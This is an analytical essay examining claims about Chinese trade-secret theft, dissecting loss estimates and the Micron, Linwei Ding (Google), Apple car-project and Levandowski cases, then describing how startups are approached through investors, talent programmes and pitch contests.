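The economic espionage charge required only a state-owned beneficiary, so it doesn't show that spies were involved, and Lyons names no intelligence officer in this case either. The only company convicted was Taiwanese, so the theft is rated "no link shown".

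Micron estimated its losses at up to $8.75 billion, more than 140 times UMC's fine. That figure is the victim's own, and in the Sinovel case the judge accepted much less than AMSC had claimed. The industry also did not shift away from Micron, which is still one of the world's largest memory makers. The US Commerce Department put Fujian Jinhua on its Entity List, which restricts sales of American technology to listed companies.

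Lyons also describes Micron's separate dispute with Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), a state-owned chipmaker also on the Entity List. YMTC sued Micron for patent infringement in a US court. Micron replied that YMTC had stolen its trade secrets and patented them. Before trial, the court ordered Micron to hand over 73 printed pages of source code. Micron argued that the damage would be irreversible once paper copies left a controlled environment, and that the US government had called YMTC a security threat. A federal appeals court refused to intervene, and Micron's petition to the Supreme Court also failed.

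Lyons's conclusion that American courts "enforced the theft" goes too far. Both sides in a lawsuit must disclose evidence, and judges usually restrict source code to outside lawyers and experts. Lyons does not report that the code reached YMTC's engineers. The code could still leak, but Micron's claim that YMTC stole its secrets is so far only an argument in a lawsuit.

### Did theft move the industries?

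Lyons sees the same pattern in high-speed rail, drones, electric-car batteries and port cranes, but he doesn't name a theft in any of them. He also describes state subsidies that push prices down, and these could drive foreign companies out of a market even if the Chinese producers had licensed or invented everything they sold.

David Shedd made the broader claim to a House committee in June 2026 that theft combined with foreign investment had turned China from a $1.3 trillion economy in 2001 into one of nearly $21 trillion in 2025. Growth of that size has many causes, including foreign investment, which is legal.

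Better evidence comes from East Germany, whose spies stole industrial technology from the West throughout the Cold War. Ciuriak and Ptashkina (2021), in *Quantifying Trade Secret Theft*, cite a study that found the productivity gap between the two Germanys would have been 6.3 percentage points wider without the spying. They calculate that the gain was about 0.3 per cent of East German income a year. State espionage can therefore help an economy noticeably. But East Germany was unusually well placed to use what it stole, because it shared West Germany's industrial traditions. Even so, it remained behind West Germany.

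Cohen objects that the theft narrative hides how much China now invents for itself. He told the senators that Chinese companies increasingly license technology to foreign companies, including American ones, for example in pharmaceuticals. He also brought a 1987 report in which Congress's technology office warned that China could greatly narrow the gap with the United States within thirty years. On this view, the thefts may have sped up a change that was coming anyway.

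Patent counts, which Cohen also cites, are weaker support. China accounted for about a third of the world's new patent filings in 2015, but many were "petty" patents, which officials grant without asking how inventive the idea is. Cohen acknowledges that China has produced many low-quality patents. A company can also steal a design and then improve on it, so invention does not rule out theft.

### Where the $300 billion and the $400–600 billion come from

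The $300 billion figure comes from the Commission on the Theft of American Intellectual Property, a private body chaired by Dennis Blair, a former director of national intelligence, and Jon Huntsman, a former ambassador to China. The IP Commission (2013) reviewed other studies and wrote that annual losses were likely to be comparable to US exports to Asia, then over $300 billion, but it called the exact figure "unknowable". The estimate covered theft by all countries, and the commission thought China was responsible for 50 to 80 per cent of the problem. Even Cohen described it to the Senate as an estimate of losses to China alone.

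The same report calls the PLA a key player in hacking, but also says that much of China's cyber theft comes from the "undirected, uncoordinated actions" of citizens and companies pursuing their own commercial interests.

One study that the commission reviewed estimated losses from China alone. In it, the US International Trade Commission, a federal agency, estimated that Chinese infringement cost American companies $48.2 billion in 2009 in lost sales, royalties and licence fees. Many companies could not calculate their losses, so the agency gave a range of $14.2 billion to $90.5 billion. These figures cover intellectual property generally, not just stolen secrets.

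At the April 2026 hearing, Tillis opened with a higher estimate of $400 billion to $600 billion a year, IPWatchdog reported. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Sounds the Alarm on Chinese Theft of American Intellectual Property* attributes all of it to China and puts it at about $5,000 per taxpayer. Lyons traced the $600 billion to the IP Commission's 2017 numbers, according to the Coalition for Prosperous America's *On Capitol Hill, China Themes Increasingly Center on Trade Theft*.

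He was right about the upper figure. The IP Commission (2017) estimated that intellectual property theft cost the United States between $225 billion and $600 billion a year, again including theft by people of every nationality. The $400 billion probably comes from William Evanina, then a senior US counterintelligence official, who said in 2015 that economic espionage by hackers cost that much. The commission repeated his number and said it had found no evidence against it. If so, the senators' range runs from an official's estimate for hacking to the top of a separate estimate for all intellectual property theft.

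Takash (2019), in *Bad math on Chinese IP theft is used to justify trade war*, pointed out that a 2018 report from the US Trade Representative's office cited the commission's range as the cost of Chinese theft alone, although the range covered theft by all countries. News outlets repeated the claim.

### The 1 to 3 per cent method

The IP Commission built its 2017 range from three parts:

- **Counterfeit and pirated goods.** The commission valued these at $143 billion to $203 billion and assumed that a fifth of them replaced genuine sales, which gives $29 billion to $41 billion.
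- **Pirated software.** It took 0.1 per cent of an $18 trillion economy, or $18 billion.
- **Trade-secret theft.** It took 1 to 3 per cent of the same economy, or $180 billion to $540 billion.

The totals are $227 billion and $599 billion. Trade secrets make up about 80 per cent of the lower total and 90 per cent of the higher one, so the range depends almost entirely on the 1 to 3 per cent estimate for trade secrets.

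That percentage comes from a 2014 report by the accounting firm PwC and CREATe, a non-profit that helps companies protect their secrets. CREATe's head attached it to her Senate testimony, Passman (2014), in *Statement of Pamela Passman*. The report does not add up any actual thefts. It looks at other activities, nearly all of them illegal, as a share of either US or world GDP, or in one case the GDP of a group of developing countries:

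| Activity | Share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Fraud by employees | 5% |
| Illegal money flows out of developing countries | 3.7% |
| US tax evasion | 3.25% |
| Corruption | 2.9% |
| US research and development | 2.7% |
| Black markets | 2.5% |
| Illegal drugs in the US | 1.4% |
| Software piracy | 0.1% |

According to the report, most of these fall between 1 and 3 per cent, and therefore trade-secret theft does too. But only four of the eight are in that range, and one of those is research spending, which is not a crime. Software piracy is probably the item on the list most similar to trade-secret theft, and using it alone would have given an estimate of $18 billion.

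This calculation does not isolate China or spying, and its result does not depend on what the MSS does. It covers theft by dishonest employees, competitors and organised criminals of any nationality, and the report's examples of states that steal include France and South Korea.

Ciuriak and Ptashkina point out that these activities have little in common with trade-secret theft except that they are illegal. They also compare the estimate with the roughly $100 million a year that US courts award for stolen trade secrets. If the true loss were $180 billion, companies would be recovering less than 0.1 per cent of it, after spending heavily to protect those secrets.

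They propose a comparison with retail losses instead. American shops lose about 1.62 per cent of their stock to shoplifting, dishonest staff and similar causes. Applying that rate to the $128.75 billion that foreigners paid to use American intellectual property in 2019 gives about $2 billion.

This estimate is probably too low. Companies never license many of their most valuable secrets, so the $128.75 billion excludes those secrets. Copied files are also harder to count than stolen goods, because the owner still has the originals. The loss that the judge found in the Sinovel case alone equals more than a quarter of the estimated total for a year.

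An Australian figure lies in between. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS 2026) took an estimate of A$2.8 billion in Australian business losses and assumed for the sake of argument that China was responsible for all of it. That is about 0.1 per cent of Australia's GDP (UTS misplaces the decimal point and prints 0.001 per cent).

| Estimate | Amount a year | Whose theft | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
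| US International Trade Commission, for 2009 | $48.2 billion | China | Infringement of US intellectual property |
| IP Commission, 2013 | Over $300 billion | All countries | All intellectual property theft |
| Evanina, 2015 | $400 billion | Not limited to China | Economic espionage by hacking |
| IP Commission, 2017 | $225–600 billion | Anyone | Fake goods, pirated software, trade secrets |
| Ciuriak and Ptashkina, 2021 | About $2 billion | Foreign thieves | Trade secrets |

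Estimates this far apart are guesses, and none of them gives the cost of spying by the Chinese state. To derive that cost from the 1 to 3 per cent estimate, one would need reliable figures, which nobody has, for how much trade-secret theft is foreign, how much of the foreign theft is Chinese, and how much of the Chinese theft the state directed or supported.

Cohen's resignation as an adviser to the IP Commission makes sense against this background. He thought that the data were overstated and that many of the complaints did not involve intellectual property. He also argues that talk of "theft" leads Washington to demand criminal enforcement when most disputes are civil. He says foreign companies often win in China's civil courts, although few sue there and the data are incomplete. Lyons considers civil claims against state-backed Chinese companies practically useless, because US judgments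 are unenforceable against companies with no American assets and victims cannot obtain evidence in China. Both may be right, since winning an ordinary dispute in China does not show how the courts would treat a claim against a business the state wants to protect.

### What the silence of victims can prove

Lyons told the committee that most thefts stay hidden because victims are frightened and accounting rules are lax, which is the usual reply to doubts about the totals. Some victims also don't know that anyone has copied their files. The IP Commission adds that executives may write off theft in a profitable market as a cost of doing business, and Lyons says small companies cannot afford to investigate and sue.

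This is a good reason to think that court cases understate the problem, but it doesn't support the estimate of 1 to 3 per cent, which nobody derived from reported cases. When thefts go unreported, both the number of thieves and their nationality remain unknown.

Companies are also more likely to stay silent about a theft when the damage is small or appears years later as a few lost contracts. AMSC could not have hidden the loss of its main customer and half its staff. A young AI company whose training method leaks might lose a few contracts years later and never learn why a competitor caught up.

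### The 224 cases

CSIS, a Washington think tank, has listed 224 publicly reported instances of Chinese espionage against the United States since 2000. The list covers military and political spying and covert influence as well as commercial theft. It excludes spying on American companies inside China, the smuggling of controlled goods, and more than 1,200 lawsuits over intellectual property.

Of the incidents where CSIS could identify the actor and the purpose, 54 per cent were attempts to get commercial technology. Chinese military or government employees were directly involved in 49 per cent, and private Chinese citizens in 41 per cent. CSIS does not combine the two breakdowns, so its percentages can't be used to work out how many of the commercial thefts involved officials. The list includes the Sinovel case, although prosecutors did not tie any intelligence service to it.

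The entries also differ widely in size. One covers Unit 61398's hacking of 115 American victims, while another covers a single engineer with files from one employer. Some incidents appear twice. For example, the list has two entries, under different dates, for the intrusions into 23 gas pipeline companies between December 2011 and June 2012. *Survey of Chinese-linked Espionage in the United States Since 2000*, an earlier version with 152 cases, lists them once. Some of the growth from 152 to 224 cases therefore comes from entries added for older years, not from new spying.

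CSIS calls its own list "more anecdotal than we would like" and says it probably underestimates the problem. It also warns that a rise in cases could reflect greater willingness to report them. The Bradford Era's *House report* (2025) is less careful with the number, and its headline places 224 incidents "in three years". CSIS says only that the cost can't be measured precisely and that estimates for commercial and technological espionage "run into the billions of dollars".

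## Linwei Ding at Google and the Apple car engineers

None of the three industrial cases produced public proof that Chinese spies or officials took part in the theft. American prosecutors seemed to come closer to such proof in an AI case in January 2026, when a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of economic espionage. It was the first such conviction over AI technology. In August the trial judge threw out the espionage conviction but left Ding convicted of ordinary trade-secret theft. The judge's decision depended largely on the dates of events in the case.

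### What Ding copied

Google hired Ding in 2019 to write software that helps graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most companies use to train AI models, run efficiently in its data centres. His job gave him access to confidential documents about those data centres. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded such documents to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 until 2 May 2023.

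Ding copied text and screenshots from Google's internal website into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes into PDFs and uploaded them. A member of Google's security team testified, according to The Wire China, that this removed details the monitoring software used to spot confidential documents, such as the author's name and the original folder. Google's software for tracking uploads and downloads recorded six million events a day.

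The files described Google's systems for training AI models: its own AI chips (Tensor Processing Units), its GPU systems, a custom network card, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. Prosecutors did not list any model weights or training methods among the stolen secrets. Anyone using the designs would still have needed the chips, or a factory able to make them. Steve Novak, a defence expert, testified that nobody could plausibly rebuild Google's system, or even parts of it, from the documents at issue. If he is right, the theft did less harm, but a trade secret can be valuable even if it doesn't contain everything needed to rebuild a system.

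Reports of the case give very different figures for how much he took, mostly because they count different things:

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| More than 500 files | Prosecutors' first count of the confidential files, from 2024 |
| More than 1,000 files | The same uploads, as prosecutors counted them in February 2025 |
| 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages | Everything he uploaded, as prosecutors presented it at trial |
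| 105 documents, 2,425 pages | The part that prosecutors said contained trade secrets |

The "more than two thousand pages" in official statements refers to the last row. Trade secrets made up about a twelfth of the documents and a sixth of the pages. Some news outlets were still reporting 500 files when the judge sentenced Ding in September 2026.

### Rongshu and the first search for money

Ding had been talking to a recruiter in China since 2020. The recruiter put him in touch with six companies, without much success. One turned him down for having too little experience in GPU research, and another worried that his skills were too specific to Google.

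In May 2022 Ding had a video call with Yuan Ye, the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing data security startup that had funding from the payments company Ant Group. Ding made his first uploads that same month. In June Yuan offered to make him chief technology officer for 100,000 yuan a month, then about $14,800, plus a bonus and shares. Ding accepted and did not tell Google.

That August, Yuan asked whether Ding knew Google's internal website and could tell Rongshu's software team about it. Ding said it would be better to wait until he was back in China. When Yuan asked about confidentiality, Ding replied that the documents were confidential but that what a person knows after leaving the job is not. US law draws a similar line between trade secrets and lawfully acquired skills. But by then Ding had uploaded nearly 600 documents.

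Ding was in China from late October 2022 until March 2023, and OpenAI released ChatGPT during the trip. He and Yuan planned to buy a large number of AI chips and build a supercomputer that could train a large language model. In April they met three big venture capital firms, IDG Capital, Sequoia's Chinese arm and Sinovation Ventures, but none invested. Sinovation wanted a more detailed explanation of how the system would work, even though Ding had thousands of pages of Google's internal documents. This fits the defence's account. The Wire China reports that prosecutors presented no evidence that Ding had forwarded the alleged trade secrets to anybody or reopened the notes after uploading them.

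### Zhisuan, the talent programme and the borrowed badge

Ding left Rongshu in late April 2023 and set up his own company, Zhisuan. On 30 May he applied to MiraclePlus, a Beijing programme that invests in startups and trains their founders. Lu Qi, a former Microsoft executive, runs it.

Prosecutors told the jury that Ding lied to MiraclePlus as well as to Google. He named a Google vice-president he had never met as a reference, and gave an email address he had set up himself. When MiraclePlus asked to speak to the vice-president, Ding downloaded a program for disguising his voice. It is unclear whether the call took place. He also sent a product video, which according to prosecutors showed Google's technology and not his own. MiraclePlus accepted him in August.

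In early November Ding wrote to Lu that Lingang Group, a state-owned company in Shanghai, would help invest 10 million yuan in Zhisuan, and that it would also provide computing power if Lu took part. The next day he met officials at a government-sponsored technology zone in Chongqing. His list of prospective customers included Sugon, a state-owned maker of supercomputers, and a research institute under the industry ministry.

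On 20 November Ding signed an agreement that gave a MiraclePlus affiliate seven per cent of Zhisuan in return for capital. Four days later he pitched the company to investors in Beijing. In his slides he cited his work on Google's computing platform and proposed to "replicate and upgrade it" for Chinese conditions. In December he applied to a talent programme overseen by Shanghai's Xuhui district, and promised in his application to help China reach an international standard in computing infrastructure.

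Google thought Ding was in California for part of this time. He had given his employee badge to an intern, who scanned it at the office on 4, 6 and 8 December while he was in China. The intern testified that Ding had not told her he was raising money, and that employees often scanned badges for colleagues after Google began requiring them to come in. Google should have been able to tell from the location of his laptop that he was away, but it didn't notice the mismatch.

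Google did notice a new batch of 66 files that Ding had uploaded to another personal account on 2 December. An investigator called him on 8 December. Ding said he had wanted a record of his work and had no plans to leave, and he signed a statement that he had deleted all confidential files. The investigator closed the case. Later that month Ding downloaded the earlier collection to his personal computer and resigned.

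A tip from outside the company about his pitch in Beijing exposed Ding. Google locked him out of its network, searched its logs and found the older uploads. FBI agents searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence intelligence official who follows such cases, called Google's handling of the insider threat "horrific". Google had every tool it needed to catch Ding, so the episode gives some support to Lyons's claim that companies cannot defend themselves alone, though better use of its own logs might have been enough. A startup without such logs would have struggled to work out what had been taken, even after the tip.

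### The verdict and the case for espionage

The jury heard 11 days of evidence and argument and deliberated for about three hours. On 29 January 2026 it found Ding guilty of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, with one count of each crime for each category of stolen secrets.

Prosecutors did not claim that an official had recruited Ding. Casey Boome, an assistant US attorney, told the jury that Ding had stolen to get rich, make his company succeed and help government-controlled organisations in China meet their AI goals. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the evidence showed that he meant to benefit two state-controlled entities by helping with an AI supercomputer and custom chips.

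In the same press release, a senior FBI official went further than the prosecutors and said that Ding stole "on behalf of China's government". *Justice Department Marks First Successful Prosecution of Chinese AI-Related Economic Espionage* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, used almost the same words. The phrase suggests an arrangement between Ding and the Chinese government, which the prosecutors had not tried to prove.

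The defence described Ding as an engineer who took notes for his career and wanted to start a business, as many people in Silicon Valley do. In his closing argument, Ding's lawyer Grant Fondo mocked the idea that his client had spent months intending to do things "that he never actually did", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

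### Why the judge threw out the espionage counts

Economic espionage requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Before the trial, Ding's lawyers argued that it also requires a government to have sponsored or coordinated the theft, much as the note to the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction suggests. Judge Vince Chhabria rejected this in June 2025. According to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025), he reasoned that the text of the law does not mention sponsorship and that a thief can be guilty without ever passing the secrets on.

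Chhabria let the charges proceed because an internal Zhisuan memo discussed selling services to public universities and city governments. He was less persuaded by the argument that Ding knew of China's AI policies and wanted to advance them. He wrote that it "seems dubious" that Ding meant to benefit the government, and not just himself, by taking an opportunity it offered. A benefit to China as a country would not be enough to support the charges.

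After the trial, the dispute was mainly about timing. The indictment dated the thefts between June 2022 and 17 April 2023, but the evidence of Ding's interest in working with state bodies dated from September to December 2023. According to The Wire China, he uploaded 55 of the 105 trade-secret documents between May and July 2022. Zhisuan did not exist at that time, and the only company known to be offering him a job was private.

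Prosecutor Boome argued that a reasonable jury could infer from Ding's later conduct that he had planned to work with Chinese state bodies from the start. Judge Chhabria called this "too great a leap" at a hearing in May, according to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*.

The prosecution also relied on the download of December 2023, when Ding moved the files from his cloud account to his own computer. By then he had met state-owned companies and was applying to the talent programme, so his intentions towards the government were easier to prove. If the download was itself a theft, it would coincide with this evidence of intent. Chhabria doubted that it was, because Ding already had the documents and was only moving them. At a second hearing, in June, he added that prosecutors had never told the jury that the download was a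 theft. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* reports that Fondo said they could have fixed the problem at trial "with a few sentences".

The talent application also came too late to fill the gap. It showed what Ding hoped for in December 2023, about eight months after the last date in the charges.

On 20 August 2026 Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. He wrote that nothing at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China had government ties, or that Ding intended to give trade secrets to anyone in the government. At most, the evidence suggested that by late 2023 Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to the order, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage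 after US jury conviction* (Miller, 2026) reports that Chhabria called the case a "rare criminal trial" in which the government had won a conviction without enough evidence on one element.

The remark about making money is less persuasive than the argument about dates. A state-owned company that buys a supercomputer it could not otherwise have built benefits from the sale, even if the seller only wants the money. Chhabria himself had treated planned sales to government bodies as enough to bring the charge. If Ding had met Lingang in early 2022, before the uploads, the espionage verdict might well have survived.

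### Sentence, sanctions and appeals

The theft convictions stood. Prosecutors asked for nearly six years in prison, while Ding's lawyers asked for three months of home confinement. The sentencing guidelines recommended zero to six months. On 1 September Chhabria exceeded that range, sentencing Ding to 12 months less a day in prison and two years of supervised release, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that he called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property".

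Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a fine. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, puts the fine at $2,500, but Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* reports $25,000.

The guideline range of zero to six months is surprisingly low for technology that officials had described as vital to national security. In the case of the MSS officer Xu Yanjun, an estimated loss of about $50 million contributed to a 20-year sentence. Chhabria apparently did not count the value of Google's technology as a loss in the same way.

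On 19 October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three investment entities linked to MiraclePlus. It used a 2023 law that targets foreigners who knowingly take part in or benefit from a significant theft of American trade secrets. Americans may no longer buy significant amounts of the five entities' shares or debt, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The law does not require that the theft benefit a foreign government, so the sanctions do not contradict the August ruling.

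The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports that MiraclePlus denied investing in Zhisuan and said nobody had contacted it beforehand. The State Department says MiraclePlus provided seed money for a stake. The agreement Ding signed supports the State Department's account but does not prove that any money changed hands, and Google exposed him only about six weeks later. If MiraclePlus did invest, Ding may still have deceived it. It saw his video and his boasts about Google, but he had also given it a false reference.

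China's commerce ministry expressed "firm opposition" to the sanctions and promised unspecified "necessary measures". It said China's progress in AI came from long-term research and independent innovation and had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets. Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) also reports that the Justice Department is appealing against the dismissal of the espionage counts. Ding is appealing against his theft conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

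The prosecutors' appeal has a reasonable chance. The appeals court must decide whether any rational jury could have convicted on the evidence, and 12 jurors did so within about three hours. If the prosecutors win, the court can restore the verdict without another trial.

### Lyons's reading and the argument over intent

Lyons made Google one of his main case studies in April 2026, less than three months after the jury's verdict. The verdict still stood then, so people could cite it as proof that an engineer had stolen AI secrets for the Chinese government's benefit. They have not been able to do so since August, and the appeal would have to succeed before they could again.

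Even the full verdict would have given little support to the claim of "a U.S. startup versus the PLA". The charges mention neither the PLA nor the MSS, and Google is one of the largest companies in the world. The startups in the case were Chinese, and one belonged to Ding. Lingang's offer comes closest to state support, but there is no public evidence that Lingang knew about the stolen files or paid Ding. The case rates as "no link shown" on the four-degree scale.

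Someone who accepts Lyons's account of incentives could reply that the law uses the wrong test. If the state rewards theft without ordering it, the thief will nearly always be thinking about money, and a test based on intent to help the government will miss the people the system is designed to attract. Ding fits this description well. He quoted national AI policy to investors and looked for state-owned partners as soon as he had something to sell.

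The legal test is wider than this objection assumes, because knowing that the Chinese government will benefit is enough. Chhabria also ruled that no official needs to be involved. Congress or the courts could widen the test further only by counting general awareness of Chinese industrial policy as knowledge of a benefit to the government. Because that policy covers almost every advanced technology, nearly any engineer who took secrets to a Chinese company would then be guilty of economic espionage, and the separate offence of trade-secret theft would have little use in cases involving China.

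The case better supports Lyons's complaint about weak deterrence. Ding copied documents for almost a year, lied to Google's investigator and came within a day of leaving the country. He received about a sixth of the prison term prosecutors wanted. Longer sentences for theft would strengthen deterrence without requiring prosecutors to prove that a thief intended to benefit the Chinese government.

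### Three engineers from Apple's car project

Apple, another of Lyons's main case studies, spent about a decade trying to build a self-driving car. Prosecutors charged three engineers who had worked on the project and had links to Chinese competitors:

| Engineer | What prosecutors said he took | Where he was going | Charges and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaolang Zhang | Circuit-board designs and lab equipment | XPeng, a Chinese electric-car maker | Arrest in 2018 for trade-secret theft; guilty plea in 2022; 120 days in prison |
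| Jizhong Chen | More than 2,000 files, including manuals and diagrams, and photographs of the workspace | He had applied to a Chinese self-driving company | Arrest in 2019 for trade-secret theft; he pleaded not guilty |
| Weibao Wang | Thousands of documents, including source code | The US subsidiary of a Chinese company developing self-driving cars | Six counts of theft or attempted theft of trade secrets, made public in 2023; he had left for China in 2018 |

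Zhang told Apple he was moving back to China to be near his sick mother, then mentioned that he would be working for XPeng. Agents arrested him at San Jose airport as he was leaving for China. XPeng said it had no sign that he had passed on anything from Apple. Wang accepted his new job more than four months before he told Apple he was leaving. Agents searched his home, and he flew to Guangzhou that night.

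Prosecutors did not charge economic espionage in any of the three cases or allege that a Chinese official had asked for the files. All three rate as "no link shown". They resemble the early part of Ding's case, in which an engineer who has been offered a job in China, or has applied for one, collects his employer's documents before leaving. Zhang was going to a private company, and in the charges against the other two, prosecutors described their prospective employers as commercial competitors.

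### The same theft between American companies

Anthony Levandowski did much the same thing but stayed in California. A leading engineer in Google's self-driving-car programme, now Waymo, he downloaded thousands of files from an internal server, then left to found a self-driving-truck company, which Uber soon bought. He pleaded guilty to one of 33 charges of trade-secret theft. The judge called the theft the "biggest trade secret crime I have ever seen". According to the US Department of Justice, Levandowski was sentenced to 18 months in prison, fined $95,000 and ordered to pay Waymo about $756,000.

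Apart from where the information was going, Levandowski's conduct was much like Ding's. Both men worked for Google, copied large numbers of internal files and planned businesses in the same field. Ding did more to hide his actions, and he dealt with state-owned companies, though only after he had done most or all of the copying. Insiders steal from technology companies when a competitor or an investor will pay for what they know, whether or not a foreign government encourages them. A Chinese buyer is therefore weak evidence that the Chinese government directed the theft.

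In April 2025, Judge Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved another country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. Levandowski's prosecution suggests that Ding could have expected theft charges wherever he had taken the files. The judge's suspicion is more plausible for the espionage counts, which he later threw out.

Levandowski's sentence was longer than Ding's and more than four times as long as Zhang's, although his files went to an American company. He never served it, because President Trump pardoned him in January 2021.

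## How startups are said to be approached: investors, talent programmes and personal contacts

US counterintelligence officials warn that startup founders may willingly hand over their technology to an investor, a contest judge or a client who pays for advice, whereas Google and Apple lost files to employees who copied them. Most such dealings between founders and outsiders are legal. Lyons complained to the Senate Judiciary Committee that American law punishes only the taking of a trade secret, and not the funds, recruiters and front companies involved in the earlier stages.

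Hannas (2025), in *Innovation in the Crosshairs*, sorted China's methods into three groups for the Senate's small-business committee. The illegal methods are insider theft and hacking, and the legal ones are investment, acquisitions, startup accelerators and targeted hiring. He called talent programmes, front organisations and paid visits to China "extralegal" because nobody supervises them and their legality is unknown.

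Hannas tracked Chinese technology collection at the CIA and now does so at the Georgetown centre that Toner runs. He says it is "pure myth" that opportunists do this informal collection, and that about 100,000 "S&T intelligence operatives" support it. However, the study he cites for that number is about monitoring foreign science through open sources. Reading published papers and patents is lawful, so the figure is not a count of spies.

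Taking or using a trade secret without the owner's permission is theft. An investor who asks for a startup's code and is given it hasn't stolen it. But if the investor had promised to keep the code confidential and then passed it to a competitor, the founder would have grounds to sue.

### Venture money with a state behind it

At a July 2025 hearing of the Senate Committee on Small Business and Entrepreneurship, a senator asked how China most often exploits startups. Emily de La Bruyère, a China analyst at FDD, named investment first. She said Chinese funds look for companies that are close to bankruptcy or so short of cash that they will take money from anyone (*Innovation in the Crosshairs*, hearing record, 2026).

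The National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC) is the US office that warns companies about foreign spying. Its *Protecting U.S. Emerging Technology Companies from Investment by Foreign Threat Actors* (2024) describes how an investor may send money through a fund in the United States or a third country, which obscures its origin. The investor may also structure the deal to avoid the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for security risks. Before paying, the investor may ask for confidential data as part of due diligence, the usual checks before an investment. Some American and European companies say that Chinese investors withdrew their offers once they had the data.

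NCSC admits that some of its warning signs are also "routine legal tactics", and its examples include few names. In one, a British company agreed to a Chinese takeover and began transferring technology in return for part of the price. The buyer then abandoned the deal, leaving the company facing bankruptcy. In another, the head of an American startup told Congress that some Chinese venture firms may pay a startup's employees for its technology and then fund a competitor. The executive was suing defendants in China for trade-secret theft at the time.

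Only one example concerns an AI startup. *U.S. and Canada Sound Alarm on Startup Espionage Threats* (ClearanceJobs, 2025) retells it from a counterintelligence briefing. In this account, a state-backed fund courted a deep-learning company for nearly two years, bought a small stake and took a board seat. The fund used its access to internal data to work out the company's core algorithms, and a competitor in the investor's country then released an almost identical product. The article names neither the company nor the fund, so outsiders cannot check the story. If the story is accurate, it describes theft by a state-backed investor but does not show that the MSS ran the operation.

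A company can receive Chinese state money without any known theft. According to Hunterbrook Media's *The "Harvard" Startup That Became A "Little Dragon" in China*, the state-owned China Electronics Corp. has reportedly funded BrainCo, a brain-technology company that began at Harvard in 2015, since about 2017. The United States has sanctioned China Electronics. A founder who knowingly accepts such money may be helping China's industrial policy but is not a victim of espionage.

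Official lists of suspect investors are not conclusive either. In January 2024 the Pentagon added the venture firm IDG Capital, which has invested in more than 1,600 companies, to its list of Chinese military companies, then removed it that December. Lyons complains that the electronics maker Xiaomi overturned a similar listing in court because the Pentagon could not produce enough unclassified evidence.

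David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, gave the strongest version of the official case in June 2026. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *China's Economic Espionage and Subnational Influence in the United States* (2026) records his claim that the party has "weaponized venture capital" to get technology it could not obtain legally. His opening statement did not name any startups. In his written evidence, quoted by the news site Domino Theory, he asked how the FBI should handle a partly Chinese-owned company that wants to buy a self-driving startup in a "perfectly legal" deal. That is a fair national security question, but it concerns technology that China could obtain legally.

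### "Drafting"

James Mulvenon, who wrote a 2013 book on Chinese industrial espionage with Hannas and another colleague, describes a less obvious risk that he calls "drafting". Chinese-backed investors buy into a Pentagon-funded startup until the level of foreign ownership ends its federal funding. Many young defence companies depend on Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR), a programme through which the Pentagon and other agencies pay small firms to develop new technology. A startup that loses this funding may need the investors more than ever, and they benefit from research that American taxpayers have already paid for.

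Official sources confirm parts of this. NCSC warns that a startup can lose government contracts or funding if a hostile foreign investor gains a foothold. A 2021 Pentagon study found that companies in the SBIR programme had taken venture capital from Chinese sources, including state-owned enterprises. According to SBTC's *Analysis of May 2025 SSBEC Report on Chinese Influence in SBIR* (2025), researchers in China had also analysed the US Navy's SBIR awards over time and catalogued the companies that received the most. Anyone picking targets for drafting would need such a catalogue, but so would anyone who wanted to know what the Navy was buying.

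The only evidence that investors deliberately cut off a company's funding is one founder's account. Neither NCSC's guidance nor the Pentagon study's findings confirm it. A struggling founder who sold shares to the only willing buyer and then failed a government check would tell much the same story, even if the buyer had only wanted a return on the investment.

The plan would also be unreliable, because an investor could not count on a Chinese connection to end a company's funding. Joni Ernst, the Republican who chaired the small-business committee, told the July 2025 hearing that 64 per cent of the SBIR applications flagged for foreign risk remained eligible for money. In a letter to the defence secretary, she listed six of the programme's 25 biggest Pentagon award winners as having worrying ties to the Chinese Communist Party. The six still received nearly $180 million in 2023 and 2024.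 Ernst offers these figures as proof that the checks are too weak.

### Pitch contests

For years, Chinese government bodies and organisations linked to them have held pitch contests in American and Canadian cities, where founders present their companies to judges in the hope of winning money. According to a 2025 joint bulletin from NCSC and its Canadian counterparts, entrants may have to give details of their patents, finances and business strategy, along with personal data and photographs. Winners of the early rounds get a paid trip to China to compete for cash and investment, and the final prize may depend on setting up a company there.

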